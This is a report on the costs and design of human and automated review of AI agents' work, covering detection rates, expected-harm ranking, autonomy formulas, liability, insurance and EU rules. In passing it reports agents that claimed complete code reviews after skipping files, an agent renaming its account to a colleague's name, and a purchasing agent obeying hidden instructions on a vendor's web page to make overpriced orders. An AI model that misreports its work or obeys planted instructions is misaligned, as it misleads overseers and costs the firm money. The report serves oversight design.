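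The accuracy figures include correct answers that people rightly accepted. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The whole improvement in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. The new display therefore made review slightly less work and reduced false alarms, but it let through just as many errors. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy could easily have concluded that the new display helped people catch more errors.

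The detection rates in these experiments range from 39% to 65%. The assumption in the $60 example that the reviewer catches half the errors is therefore realistic, at least for someone who spends a few minutes on unfamiliar work.

### Review in everyday projects

Developers at work take shortcuts much like those in the experiments. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described several:

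- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know themselves.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of agents' work rather than laziness. The shortcuts save time when the plan or the tests are good, but the silent defects in the 36-person experiment show how relying on tests can fail.

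Many pull requests written by programming agents have no visible review. AIDev is a public collection of such pull requests, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a widely used subset of 33,596 from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of that subset. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people helped review the remaining 16%.

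The 61% figure isn't proof that nobody looked, because maintainers can read a change without commenting. But visible participation isn't always an independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code themselves. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. People therefore seem to find AI-written code harder to review.

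Review coverage has probably improved since then. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. The samples may not be comparable, since nearly two thirds of the AIDev subset came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex.

Projects that skipped review also seem to have chosen which changes to skip. They left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Reviewers who accept code because it passes those tests are relying on changes nobody has read, even though changing a test looks harmless because customers never run it.

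### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at catching agents' errors the longer they oversee them. Their argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the machine fails.

According to this argument, AI agents ask for approval so often, and produce so much material, that people stop paying close attention. Experienced people also lose practice, and newcomers never gain it, because the agents do the work. If developers then use approvals to train or evaluate agents, careless approvals reward output that is easy to approve, and errors become harder to spot.

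| Step in the argument | Evidence with AI agents | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| People approve work without checking what matters | Experiments and interviews | Studies of people who defer to automated advice |
| Attention falls as approvals accumulate | Users' own accounts and one very small comparison | Studies of reliable automation and of alerts in medical software |
| Reviewers lose skill | Users' own accounts | Studies of earlier automation and of essay writing with chatbots |
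| Careless approvals produce worse agents | None yet | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

In a small comparison by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is consistent with a single success being enough to restore trust, but the second group had only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Detection rose during the session, but participants got feedback halfway through, so the result can't rule out fatigue over months of similar approvals.

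The evidence on skill loss is also indirect. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their programming was "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that losing skill would be harmful, but it is a gap between different people, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone's skill declines.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to track many steps at once. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this point.

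The case is strong enough to justify measuring detection rates every few months, but not to assume that they will fall. Mitchell and colleagues suggest precautions such as breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. These take time. A reviewer who spends one hour of an eight-hour day working without AI can do 42 ten-minute reviews instead of 48, though the firm also gets the work done in that hour.

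### When human help improves results

Imperfect review can still be worth having. Without it, all 71 silent defects in the 36-person experiment would have gone through, instead of 43. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite several systems that did better with human help than the agent did alone. Two of them, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

Besides checking for mistakes, users of Magentic-UI can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and answer its questions, which gives the agent information it would otherwise lack. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Asking users at the start where the family lived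 would have been more reliable than a careful review at the end.

But adding a person doesn't always help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Many of those experiments tested advice-giving AI rather than agents.

*READY or Not* (2026) measured how much human review agents need to reach a target reliability. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the study compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent's accuracy without help is therefore a poor guide to how much review it will need.

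### Replacing the reviewer with software

If people catch only about half of an agent's errors, software doesn't have to be perfect to replace human reviewers. Automated tests are the simplest substitute. They cost very little to run and always catch the errors they cover, but they miss all others. In the 36-person experiment, the supplied checks exposed all the visible failures and none of the silent defects, because the researchers had designed the experiment that way.

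One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Reviewing the tests instead of the code makes most sense when many later changes will run against the same tests, because the firm then pays for the review only once.

An AI reviewer can look for errors that nobody has written a test for, but it may not check everything. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which programming agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. This means that more than half of all reviews were incomplete and didn't say so. A firm can guard against this cheaply by having ordinary software log which files the reviewer opened.

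AI agents also have more trouble catching silent errors than visible ones. In another study cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers introduced faults into the agents' tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong but believable value.

A checker's catch rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 tasks from an agent that gets 20 of them wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct results, it flags 61 tasks, of which 12 contain an error. A person who spends ten minutes on each flagged task needs about ten hours, compared with 167 hours to review everything. If the false alarm rate is 20% instead, the reviewer flags 208 tasks and only about one in 17 contains an error, so the person would probably start dismissing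 the flags.

Software that approves an agent's actions, such as Claude Code's auto mode, involves the same trade-off. A false alarm blocks a harmless command, so the agent has to find another way or ask the user, while a miss may let through an irreversible action. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and one is dangerous, a checker that wrongly blocks 1% of safe calls will interrupt the work about ten times. A more lenient checker would interrupt less often but be more likely to approve the dangerous call.

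A firm can test both rates by running the checker on a log of past actions with some dangerous ones added, without carrying any of them out. This is worth doing even if the vendor publishes its own figures, because a checker's performance depends on the work it checks.

### Whether an AI checker shares the agent's blind spots

Catalini, Hui and Wu object that an AI checker similar to the agent may pass the same errors the agent tends to make. The objection is plausible, and the main evidence against it comes from a study by Wang and colleagues. They had Anthropic's model Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, Claude found that the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent had acted on that evidence.

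This suggests that agents often fail to use evidence they already have, and that a separate checker reading the same record could catch many of their errors. But the errors also have to be fixed once they are caught. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

The study probably overstates how well AI checkers would work in daily use. Claude was told that every run had failed, which makes a mistake much easier to find. Wang and colleagues didn't examine successful runs, so they can't say how often the same checker would raise a false alarm. And if Claude has some of the same blind spots as the agents, its annotations would leave out those errors.

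Giving the checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. Wang and colleagues report that models asked to correct their own reasoning may not improve it or may make it worse, but do better with outside feedback or with questions they answer independently. An invoice checker that looks up the original order is therefore more useful than one that only rereads the agent's explanation.

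The same applies to people. A participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that the agent's citations forced reviewers to follow the agent's path, with no way to check other sources. The new display also showed the agent's claims about which requirements it had met, even when these claims were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks beside these claims contributed to the misplaced confidence.

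A firm that uses both kinds of reviewer needs to know how many of the errors missed by the AI reviewer would be caught by a person. In the example with 200 errors in 1,000 tasks, an AI reviewer that catches 60% leaves 80. A person who reviews all 1,000 tasks and catches half of the remaining errors finds 40, at a cost of $250 each, slightly more than the $240 each is worth. If the person has mostly the same blind spots as the AI reviewer and finds only eight, the cost rises to $1,250 each. Even a person with completely different blind spots would have to concentrate on the tasks most likely to contain an error for the review to be worth its cost.

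## Deciding which actions a person must review

People can review only a small part of what a busy agent does, so the firm has to choose carefully which actions they review. If an agent saves draft emails and also deletes customer records, the deletions need review far more than the drafts do. The firm can choose systematically by estimating the likely harm from each kind of action and comparing it with the cost of a review.

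### Ranking actions by expected harm

The expected harm of an action is the chance that the agent gets it wrong, multiplied by what the error would cost. A firm can use it to sort the agent's work in five steps:

1. List the kinds of action the agent takes.
2. Estimate how often the agent gets each one wrong and what one error costs.
3. Mark the actions that someone can undo, and reduce the cost where someone is likely to notice the error in time.
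4. Rank the actions by expected harm.
5. Have a person review each action whose expected harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it.

The last step is a break-even rule, simplified by assuming that reviewers catch every error and that delays and corrections cost nothing. If reviewers catch only half the errors, a review breaks even when the action's expected harm is twice the cost of the review.

Suppose an online shop's agent takes 100 actions a day and a review costs $2.

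| Action | Number per day | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected harm per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | 90 | 5% | $2 | $0.10 |
| Pay a refund | 9 | 5% | $100 | $5 |
| Delete a batch of customer records | 1 | 1% | $40,000 | $400 |

Reviewing all 100 actions costs $200 a day. Reviewing none leads to an average loss of $454. If a person reviews only the refunds and the deletion, the shop pays $20 for review and loses $9 on the drafts, a total of $29. The deletion is the action the agent is least likely to get wrong, yet it accounts for 88% of the expected harm. Reviewing only the deletion would cut the total from $454 to $56.

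The saving depends on the ranking recognising the deletion. If it misses the deletion one time in five, the average cost rises from $29 to about $109, which is still cheaper than reviewing everything. If it misses more than about 43% of the time, reviewing all 100 actions would be cheaper for the shop.

Firms often rank actions wrongly because they sort them by type of tool rather than by what the agent does with it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes systems that require confirmation for whole categories of commands, so that writing to a temporary file triggers the same request as deleting a directory. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, but warns that very fine distinctions become a maintenance burden. For refunds, it would probably be enough to sort by amount and by whether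 the customer is new.

The estimates don't have to be precise. The shop should review the deletion whether its expected harm is $40 or $4,000, and leave the drafts alone whether theirs is one cent or fifty. Only actions near the $2 line need careful measurement. Rare errors are a harder problem because their rate is difficult to estimate. An agent that has made 200 deletions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 1.5%, so when a mistake would be expensive, it's safer to use a pessimistic figure than the observed rate of zero.

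Both works recommend that software carry out the safe actions, refuse the clearly dangerous ones and send only the rest to a person. Automatically refusing an action that nobody would approve saves the $2 cost of a review and removes the risk that a tired reviewer approves it anyway.

The ranking is also useful when there are too few reviewers. If the shop's staff have time for only six reviews a day, they should review the deletion and five refunds. This raises the daily cost from $29 to $41, so a seventh review would save the shop $3 more than it costs.

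### Actions that someone can undo

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five properties that limit how far a firm should automate an action. Reversibility lets the firm pay to undo an error instead of suffering the full loss, but only if someone notices the error.

Suppose the shop's agent changes prices and gets 1% of the changes wrong. A wrong price costs $1,000 if nobody notices it, so without any chance of correction the expected harm is $10 per change. If staff notice nine errors in ten within the hour, and each then costs $20 to put right, the expected harm is

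1% × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $1.18

This expected harm is less than the $2 cost of a review, so the agent can change prices without approval. If staff notice only half the errors in time, the expected harm rises to $5.10 and a person should check each change first. A firm could therefore make some reviews unnecessary by improving its alarms, for example with a daily list of prices that moved by more than a fifth.

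Backups make only some of an agent's work reversible. When Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, they judged that restoring the agents' own files and memory to an earlier point would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't take back an email or a payment it has sent, and the restored agent may send the payment again.

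One of their examples comes from a simulated software company. An agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up in the directory, then sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An administrator could have reversed the name change in seconds, but the account still had the wrong name when the run ended.

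For actions in the middle of the ranking, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling the user what the agent is about to do and allowing a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. This delays the agent less than a full review would, because the agent can proceed without an answer. However, it isn't strict oversight, because the action goes ahead even if the user is away.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests testing such arrangements by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to make it. A 30-second window is long enough to check the address on an email, but too short for a contract that takes ten minutes to read. If the ratio is below one, nobody can properly approve the action in time, and the firm must either let the agent act under supervision or not automate the action.

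The list also includes the severity of the harm, whether there is a check independent of the agent, and whether an adversary can influence what the agent reads. An adversary makes past error rates unreliable, because an agent may handle 10,000 ordinary supplier emails correctly and still fail every time a fraudster sends one designed to mislead it. Payments based on outsiders' messages should therefore rank higher than the agent's record alone would put them.

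### When unreviewed errors spread

So far the calculation has treated each error as separate, but an agent can repeat a mistake or build on it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

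Each order would have looked too small to review. For orders at the spending limit, the overcharge is about 8,300 rupees each, or about 333,000 over all 40. If a person had checked a random fifth of the orders as they went out, only four bad ones on average would have been sent before the first check. Reviewing a few low-ranked actions can therefore be worthwhile when one cause could affect many of them.

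Darapaneni and colleagues put this into a formula. The autonomy share, a, is the share of an agent's actions that take effect without human review. Reviewing an action costs r. An unreviewed action causes an expected harm of h when hardly any other actions go unreviewed, and β measures how much that harm grows as more of them do. The average cost per action is then

Cost = r(1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa)

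The first term is the cost of the reviews, and the second is the harm from the unreviewed actions. If β is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, each action does 2.5 times as much harm as it would under almost complete review.

To find the cheapest autonomy share, set the slope of the cost to zero:

−r + h + 2βha = 0, so a* = (r − h) / (2βh)

The firm should keep exempting actions from review until exempting the next one would add as much harm as it saves in review. The 2 appears because each extra unreviewed action is exposed to other errors and also makes the other unreviewed actions riskier.

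Darapaneni and colleagues' formula gives a share between 0 and 1 only for a limited range of h. If h is at least r, the firm should review everything. Under the formula, full autonomy is worthwhile once h falls below r/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of r when β is 1.5, although they write that it isn't worthwhile when h is below r. The table shows what happens between these two thresholds.

| Harm per action (h) | Best autonomy share | Cost at that share | Cost if nobody reviews |
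|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25r | 1.00 | 0.63r | 0.63r |
| 0.30r | 0.78 | 0.73r | 0.75r |
| 0.33r | 0.67 | 0.78r | 0.83r |
| 0.40r | 0.50 | 0.85r | 1.00r |
| 0.60r | 0.22 | 0.96r | 1.50r |
| 0.80r | 0.08 | 0.99r | 2.00r |

Reviewing everything costs r in every row. The book puts the harm in its low-stakes example at "a third" of the review cost and gives an autonomy share of 0.78. That share requires a harm of 0.3r, while a harm of exactly one third of r gives 0.67. The best share is therefore very sensitive to the estimate of harm, which few firms could make to within 10%.

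Choosing the wrong share often costs little. When h is 0.3r, reviewing the best share of actions costs 0.73r per action, compared with 0.75r for reviewing none. If a review costs $2, finding the best share would save the firm about four cents per action. In this model, partial review saves at most β/(4(1 + β)) of the review cost compared with the cheaper of reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. That limit is 15% when β is 1.5 and never more than 25%. On this model alone, a firm has little reason to prefer partial review to none when actions do little harm, or to full review when they do a lot.

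Nobody has measured h and β for a working agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week and estimate both. A week at a single autonomy share wouldn't be enough, because the log would give only one average harm and the firm has two unknowns to estimate. Suppose the average harm per unreviewed action is $0.78 when 20% of actions go unreviewed and $1.32 when 80% do. The firm can then solve for h = $0.60 and β = 1.5. With only one of those averages, it couldn't tell whether errors were spreading or just common.

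### Telling the risky actions apart

The model saves so little because it treats all actions as identical, which lets the firm choose how many to review but not which ones. Under this model, the online shop would review everything, because the average expected harm of $4.54 per action exceeds the $2 cost of a review. The best autonomy share is then zero, and the daily cost is $200. Knowing which ten actions carry nearly all the harm reduces the daily cost to $29, saving the shop $171 a day.

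In the shop example, the type of action is enough to identify the risk, but in other cases it often isn't. An agent that reads 100 medical records performs the same action each time, so the firm has to guess which answers are wrong. One clue is how sure the agent is. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists low confidence among the common triggers for stopping an agent and asking a person, alongside irreversible operations and sensitive data.

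How much review an agent's confidence saves depends on how well it predicts the agent's errors. Suppose two agents each get 20 cases in 100 wrong. The first agent's 20 least confident answers include 15 of its errors, so a perfect reviewer who checks those 20 leaves five errors. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so checking its 20 least confident answers would remove only about four errors. To get down to five, the reviewer would have to check 75 cases. At $20 a review, reviewing the second agent to that standard costs $1,100 more per 100 cases, although both agents are right equally often.

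*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 16 AI systems. Each system audited 750 cases from hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cases with confidence below a threshold went to a person.

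With a single threshold, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

Reliability = (share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. They aimed for 81% reliability on the first half, to leave a margin, then required strong statistical evidence that reliability on the second half was at least 76%.

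| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases (calculated) | about 84% | about 78% |
| Reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5 because it was worse at judging its own answers. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, Sonnet 5 had stated higher confidence in the correct one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

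Even these modest abilities save a good deal of work, since reaching 81% by reviewing cases at random would mean checking almost half of them for either system. If a clinician's review costs $20, sending 9.6 fewer cases in 100 to a person saves $1.92 per case, so a hospital could pay up to that much more per case for Sonnet 5 without increasing its total cost. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to pay more. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with this ability across the 16 systems.

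The exact percentages are less reliable than the general result. Chatrath and colleagues call the share of cases needing review at a single target noisy, because many systems state only a few different levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at judging its own answers. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points.

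Nobody reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues also had to assume the reviewers' success rate. They set it at 90%, which meant that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who resolved 67.7% of cases correctly, while GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. An agent that is better at recognising its own errors can therefore also meet the target with weaker reviewers.

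The reliability target affects how much review is needed even more than the choice of agent does. With a target of 76%, most systems could handle more than half the cases alone, but at 85% every system had to send over 90% of cases to a person. So for work that needs high reliability, an agent with this level of accuracy saves almost no review, however well the firm ranks the cases.

A firm that ranks actions by confidence alone also ignores the cost of an error. If an agent's confidence is accurate and an error loses the whole amount, a $50,000 payment it is 99% sure about has an expected loss of $500, while a $1 refund it is 60% sure about has an expected loss of 40 cents. The payment therefore needs review more than the refund, even though the agent is more confident about it. *READY or Not* allows a firm to add a separate limit on severe losses, though the hospital test treated all wrong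 verdicts alike.

### Harm to people outside the firm

A firm that ranks actions by its own losses will choose the wrong ones to review if other people bear some of the harm. If the shop's agent leaks a customer's address, the shop may lose a sale while the customer has to deal with a stalker. In the autonomy formula, the firm's h is then smaller than society's.

Suppose the firm loses 0.3r per action when few actions go unreviewed, and outsiders lose another 0.3r. Society's h is then 0.6r, so the best autonomy share for the firm and outsiders together is 0.22. The firm counts only its own loss, so it chooses a share of 0.78.

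| Average cost per action | Firm's choice (0.78) | Best for everyone (0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm | 0.73r | 0.87r |
| To outsiders | 0.51r | 0.09r |
| Total | 1.23r | 0.96r |

When a review costs $2, the firm saves 28 cents per action by reviewing less, but outsiders lose an extra 83 cents. The total cost is then higher even than under full review. Economists call such a cost to third parties an externality. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that some actions also benefit outsiders. A complete account would subtract those benefits.

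In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that a firm deploys unverified work when checking it would cost more than the losses the firm itself expects to bear from failures, and that competition pushes other firms to do the same. Harmful work is hard to tell from useful work because it passes the tests and meets the targets, whereas factory smoke is easy to see. The damage appears only later, for example when an attacker finds a weakness in code that seemed to work.

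By their measure, if agents do 1,000 hours of work, 40% of it goes unverified and the agents depart from what people want by 10%, the economy gets 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 hours of work that looks useful but isn't. If a regulator allowed only 20 such hours, firms would have to halve the agents' work, the unverified share or the departure from what people want.

The basic mechanism is sound, and the table's two columns show how it works in a single firm. How much harm it does in practice is much less clear, because Catalini, Hui and Wu don't estimate what share of agents' errors harm outsiders. One of their precedents, the property company Zillow, fits poorly. Zillow bought houses using an algorithm that set prices too high, but much of the loss appeared on its own balance sheet. It discovered its error late, and a firm that expects to bear such losses has a strong reason to check. The argument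 is stronger for leaked personal data, faulty software that other firms rely on, and wrong advice to people who can't judge it.

### Liability and insurance as replies

If the law makes the firm pay for outsiders' losses, the firm's h rises to equal society's, and the firm chooses the right autonomy share without anyone inspecting its reviews. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, liability, warranties and insurance premiums all raise the amount a firm is willing to spend on verification.

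Liability works only if it reaches most of the victims. If outsiders recover only half their losses, the firm's h is 0.45r and it leaves 41% of actions unreviewed, instead of the 22% that would be best. Recovery may be difficult because an agent's error can have several causes. In the purchasing example, the vendor planted the instructions, the search tool retrieved them, the AI model followed them, and the manufacturer allowed a month of orders without a check. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that liability can't work without a record that connects the harm to each of these steps. A firm that keeps poor records might therefore escape paying.

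The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026), which was meant to make such claims easier. Victims there still have other legal routes, including national negligence law.

Insurance can guarantee that victims get paid even when the firm has no money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues for insuring AI systems that give legal advice. Most users receive good advice, but a few bear all the losses from the system's errors and may not be able to recognise those errors. Insurance would spread those losses over all users, and premiums that rise with the error rate would give the provider a reason to improve.

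The premium has to depend on what the firm does. If an insurer covers all losses for a flat fee, an extra unreviewed action costs the firm nothing, so the firm has no reason to review any. Economists call this moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends using records of the agent's interactions to set premiums, with discounts for systems that have safeguards. In the autonomy formula, a premium that rose with the expected harm from unreviewed actions would restore the firm's reason to review.

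Insurers need loss estimates before they can set such premiums, and few exist. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from agents' activity records and information about where each agent works and how much its customers could lose. *Acting with AI* notes that insurers already sell some policies for AI liability. But insurers with little claims history to work from may charge careful and careless firms similar premiums.

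Liability can also discourage learning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites cyber insurance, where insurers and their customers sometimes preferred lawyers to safety engineers. Firms buried the findings of investigations because the findings could serve as evidence of negligence. A firm that fears its review logs will be used against it may keep fewer of them and lose the data it needs to rank its agent's actions. The paper proposes mandatory disclosure and a government database that accepts anonymous reports. It also warns against giving certified firms full immunity, because they would then have little reason to do more than the standard requires.

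Liability and insurance seem most useful where losses are easy to trace and price, such as wrong payments. They do less for harm that appears years later or is spread thinly over many people, since few victims will sue over a few dollars. The case for requiring review by law is stronger for actions that risk these kinds of harm.

### Review that the law requires

A legal duty to review overrides the ranking. Darapaneni and colleagues treat it as a constraint under which the autonomy share must be zero for some kinds of action, and the firm optimises the rest. If the law required the shop to review 30 of its 90 draft replies, the shop would pay $60 for those reviews and avoid $3 of harm, so its daily cost would rise from $29 to $86.

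Their main example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan can qualify. A share of zero is slightly too strict, because the article has exceptions, including explicit consent. Even when a person has consented, they can still ask for a human to intervene.

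Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated results. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and a person doesn't generally have to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

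Firms have more time to prepare for these duties than they expected. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Singapore's guidance for banks is closer to a ranking by expected harm. Wei You Pan writes in The Business Times that the Monetary Authority of Singapore urges financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A second framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detail on authorising and recording agents' actions and on escalating them to a person. Pan, not the regulator, proposes basing the decision about human review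 on the effect on customers, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, which are largely the same quantities as in the five steps.

Proportionate rules let a bank decide which actions a person must review, so it could comply while reviewing well below 100% of them, but it could also underestimate harm to its customers. Pan suggests collecting evidence on whether each checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the agent does or only adds delay. He accepts that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, but thinks the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

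## Limiting what an agent may do

If the online shop takes away its agent's permission to delete customer records, the shop no longer has to review the agent's deletions, but someone else has to delete the records. To decide whether such a limit is worthwhile, a firm has to compare the review and errors it avoids with the work the agent can no longer do.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Review it replaces | Work it rules out |
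|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Approval of each change | Anything that ends in a change, unless a person makes it |
| Isolated test environment | Approval of each command while the agent works | Tasks that need live data, outside services or real customers |
| List of permitted tools | Approval of each new kind of action | Solutions that need a tool nobody listed |
| Spending cap | Approval of each small purchase | Large purchases, or tasks that need a lot of computing |
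| Cap on steps or running time | Watching for an agent that is stuck | Long tasks, including some that were going well |

An agent with read-only access can still do plenty of useful work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, while engineers make the repairs. However, an agent can do harm without changing anything. In the same study, 69% of the agents surveyed retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can read a customer's file and send messages can leak the file. Read-only access therefore works best when the firm also restricts where the agent can send its output.

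**An isolated test environment**, or sandbox, is a copy of the software and data in which the agent can try things without affecting the live system. People largely don't need to approve individual commands there, but a person or a program still has to check the result before it goes live. In three of the deployments that Pan and colleagues examined, software did this with fixed checks on the agent's changes.

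A list of permitted tools barely limits an agent if one of those tools can run any command. One company avoided this by giving its agent simplified tools that hid the details of the live system. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

The limit also has to work when the agent ignores instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a separate layer of software that checks the agent's interactions against its permissions. They mention existing products that do part of this, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts an agent's access to files, passwords and outside networks. Instructing the agent not to use a tool is weaker, because the agent can still use it.

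**A spending cap** should apply to the total as well as to each purchase. The purchasing agent in the earlier example kept all 40 overpriced orders within its limit of 50,000 rupees per order. A monthly cap of 500,000 rupees would have stopped it after ten orders at that limit and cut the overcharge from about 333,000 rupees to 83,000. Total spending on computing should be capped too. Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which a single run can use more than 20 million tokens. At $8 per million, the list price for text sent to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 million tokens would cost $160, though discounts for repeated text would lower the bill.

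**A cap on steps or running time** mainly limits waste. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run, so a cap of 40 steps would stop that run long after the mistake. A cap can still help spot trouble, since repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80. A cap of 40 would stop that run without affecting normal ones.

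The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and one misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Removing its permission to edit user accounts would have prevented the renaming, but no reasonable restriction on its tools would have stopped the message, because the task required it to send messages.

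### Putting a price on a limit

To price a limit, a firm can sort its tasks by the access they need and add up the value of the tasks that the limit rules out. Suppose an agent could do 100 tasks a week, worth $1,700 after computing costs:

- 70 tasks need only reading and drafting, and are worth $10 each.
- 25 need a test environment and are worth $20 each.
- 5 need access to live systems and are worth $100 each.

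| Rule | Value kept per week | Share of $1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting only | $700 | 41% |
| Test environment allowed, live access barred | $1,200 | 71% |
| Live access allowed, with a $15 review of each live task | $1,625 | 96% |
| Everything allowed, with a $15 review of every task | $200 | 12% |

Barring live access affects 5 of the 100 tasks but removes 29% of the value. Reviewing those five tasks instead costs $75 a week and leaves $425 of their value. Reviewing all 100 would cost far more than either option, because each $15 review of a $10 draft loses $5.

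These figures leave out the cost of errors, which could change the choice between the middle two rules. Each live task is worth $85 after review, so the firm should bar live access if errors that get past the reviewer cost more than $85 per task on average. If the agent gets 5% of live tasks wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, 2.5% of live tasks have an error that the reviewer misses. Live access is then worthwhile only if a missed error costs less than $3,400 on average, ignoring the cost of redoing rejected work.

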